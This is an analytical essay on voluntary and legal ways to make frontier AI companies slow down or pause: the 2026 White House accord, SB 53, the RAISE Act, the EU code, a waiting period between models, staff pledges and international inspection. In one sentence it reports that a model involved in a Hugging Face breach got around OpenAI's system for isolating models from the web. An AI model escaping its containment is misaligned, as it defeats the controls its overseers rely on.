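On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" in the accord just means AI. The accord is one page long and voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The passages quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) set no limit on danger and no penalty, and none of the four measures requires a company to pause. The auditor assesses whether the controls are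 "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

Several of the practices were already common. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that OpenAI already had a system for isolating its models from the web, and that the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those standards could eventually include a common trigger for a pause.

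The signers disagreed about what they had achieved. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Its most useful feature may be the board committee, because directors who have received an auditor's warning cannot later claim ignorance of it. In 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder sue an ice-cream company's directors for allegedly making no effort to oversee food safety. A similar suit against an AI company's directors would be harder to win if no law required the precautions they had neglected.

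The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is similarly loose. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

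### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Some governments already hold companies to what they publish. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company may change its framework, but it must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages these risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

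New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped that rule, which was the part most like a compulsory pause.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding on paper. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. Signing is voluntary, though the EU's AI Act is binding and allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, which could dissuade it from going ahead with a model to gain a small advantage.

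Laws like these help most when the people who made a promise have left, because the company still has to follow what it published or explain the change. They do much less to stop a company from openly dropping its promise. They also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since violations of a vague rule are hard to prove.

Laws such as SB 53 may not cover the promises that matter most, either. Anthropic keeps the RSP separate from the documents it writes to comply with these laws, so the duty to follow a published framework may not extend to the RSP's promises about competitors. A false statement about those promises could still be illegal.

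### A waiting period between models

In November Amodei outlined a federal law that would do more than enforce companies' own promises. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and let the government block risky training. Constantin reports that companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would catch dangers that arise before a model goes on sale.

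Under the speed limit, a company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The rule has an unusually clear trigger because nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The company could presumably use the model for safety research in the meantime, so the people trying to align its successor could use it before the people trying to build that successor.

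Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) says he thinks this is absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that once AI was improving itself, it would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delay could be smaller, because the previous model could keep working on the next one during each wait. Some of the 14 days may also overlap with tests Anthropic would have done anyway.

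The Straits Times sees the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's own recommendation as a sign of competitive pressure. That seems right, and we would expect such a gap from a company that wants a joint slowdown but can risk only a small one alone. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Anthropic announced its wait.

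A company could weaken the rule by dividing one large advance into several small ones, none of which counted as a much stronger model. A regulator could prevent this by measuring progress from the last model that had completed a wait. Outsiders would also need records of which models had done which research, and an embedded evaluator could check these. Anthropic describes its own wait as an experiment that it may lengthen, so presumably it could also end the wait.

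A federal law would bind every American company and remove most of the antitrust problem. A frightened or greedy company would find the law much harder to escape than its own policy. But Congress could amend the law, as it did with the deficit targets, and a president who opposed it might enforce it weakly. The law could also do harm if it overrode stronger state laws. Amodei wants it to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

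Both also want companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. This would make carelessness more expensive without anyone having to agree on a trigger. But Mowshowitz doubts that liability alone is enough. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so it has too little reason to avoid the worst ones.

### What staff could do

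A company cannot train a leading model without its researchers, so they could enforce a pause themselves. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned, and he was back within five days. But those employees used their power to defeat a board that was trying to control him. Staff who expect to lose money in a pause could use the same power to resist it.

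A researcher who stops work alone gives up a job and changes little. A conditional pledge could solve this. Researchers could secretly promise a trustee to stop work on new capabilities if a stated danger appears and at least 40% of their colleagues have signed. Until enough people sign, nobody has to do anything and managers don't learn who has joined. The pledge could also require similar numbers at rival companies, so that no company's staff would have to go first. The employees who signed the July letter did not promise to stop work.

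The pledge's trigger would have to be written as carefully as one in a company's policy, and an outsider would probably have to judge whether it had been met, because staff will disagree about the danger. Signers could also back out, and few courts would make them pay damages for returning to work, so the pledge would rely mainly on their loyalty to one another.

Staff will also lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of the research, because a threat to stop work will be weaker if AI systems can do most of it. AI systems are most likely to reach that point in the middle of a crunch. Researchers who want to use this power would do better to ask for binding rules while the company still needs their work.

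Companies could make a pause easier for employees to accept by paying them partly in rivals' shares. Many employees own shares in their own company, so they lose money if it falls behind. Suppose a pause cuts the company's value by 20% and raises its rivals' value by 10%. An employee whose savings are all in the company's shares loses 20%, while one with half in the rivals' shares loses 5%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would reduce enmity, and so the temptation to cut corners. It would help less in a joint pause if every company's shares fell, and large shareholdings in competitors could raise antitrust concerns.

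A company could instead promise employees that their shares will keep vesting during a pause, or that they will get a bonus if an outside evaluator confirms that the company slowed down as promised. It would have to put these terms in employment contracts, because managers could withdraw an informal promise when money ran short. The terms would also need to cover the executives who decide whether to slow down, since they often have the most to lose.

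Giving capabilities staff other work may also help a company keep its promise. Constantin reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those people can make progress during a pause, and their status no longer depends on the next training run. The company could move them back within weeks, though an embedded evaluator would probably notice.

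Staff can also help outsiders judge whether a company means what it says. Anthropic promises to show its unredacted risk reports to most employees, to accept anonymous complaints about breaches of the policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. SB 53 also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. These measures make it harder for a company to fake a pause, though they don't enforce one.

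### Rivals abroad

All these devices would work best among companies in one country. A contract with a mutual auditor doesn't bind a developer that refuses to sign it. US inspectors have no legal power to enter a Chinese data centre, and a conditional pledge among researchers in San Francisco has no effect on a laboratory in Hangzhou. If the promise depends on every serious rival stopping, a single rival that nobody can inspect may be enough to release all the others.

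Arms control shows how much inspection matters. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspection system, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty, with each side's inspectors stationed outside one of the other's missile factories.

Governments could check whether companies were slowing down by registering AI chips and inspecting data centres. Leading models need huge numbers of specialised chips, only a few companies can make the best ones, and large data centres use enough electricity to be hard to hide. It would be much harder to tell what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one. A country could also spread its training across several sites, or find methods that needed fewer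 chips. Inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating might also let inspectors steal valuable secrets.

The United States and China have made only a small start. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each side interpret an accident correctly, but it would not reveal a secret training run. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports. These could protect the American lead without China's agreement, though they might encourage China to make more of its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count.

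Companies with a lead can slow down briefly without inspecting their rivals. Suppose American companies are 180 days ahead of their closest foreign rival, which never slows down, and a waiting period for each generation of models delays them by its full length. With a 14-day wait, the lead would last for 12 generations. With a 75-day wait, it would run out during the third. The lead might last longer if the rival makes progress partly by copying American models, but it could disappear immediately if somebody stole one. A pause of several years would require a way to check what the rival was doing.
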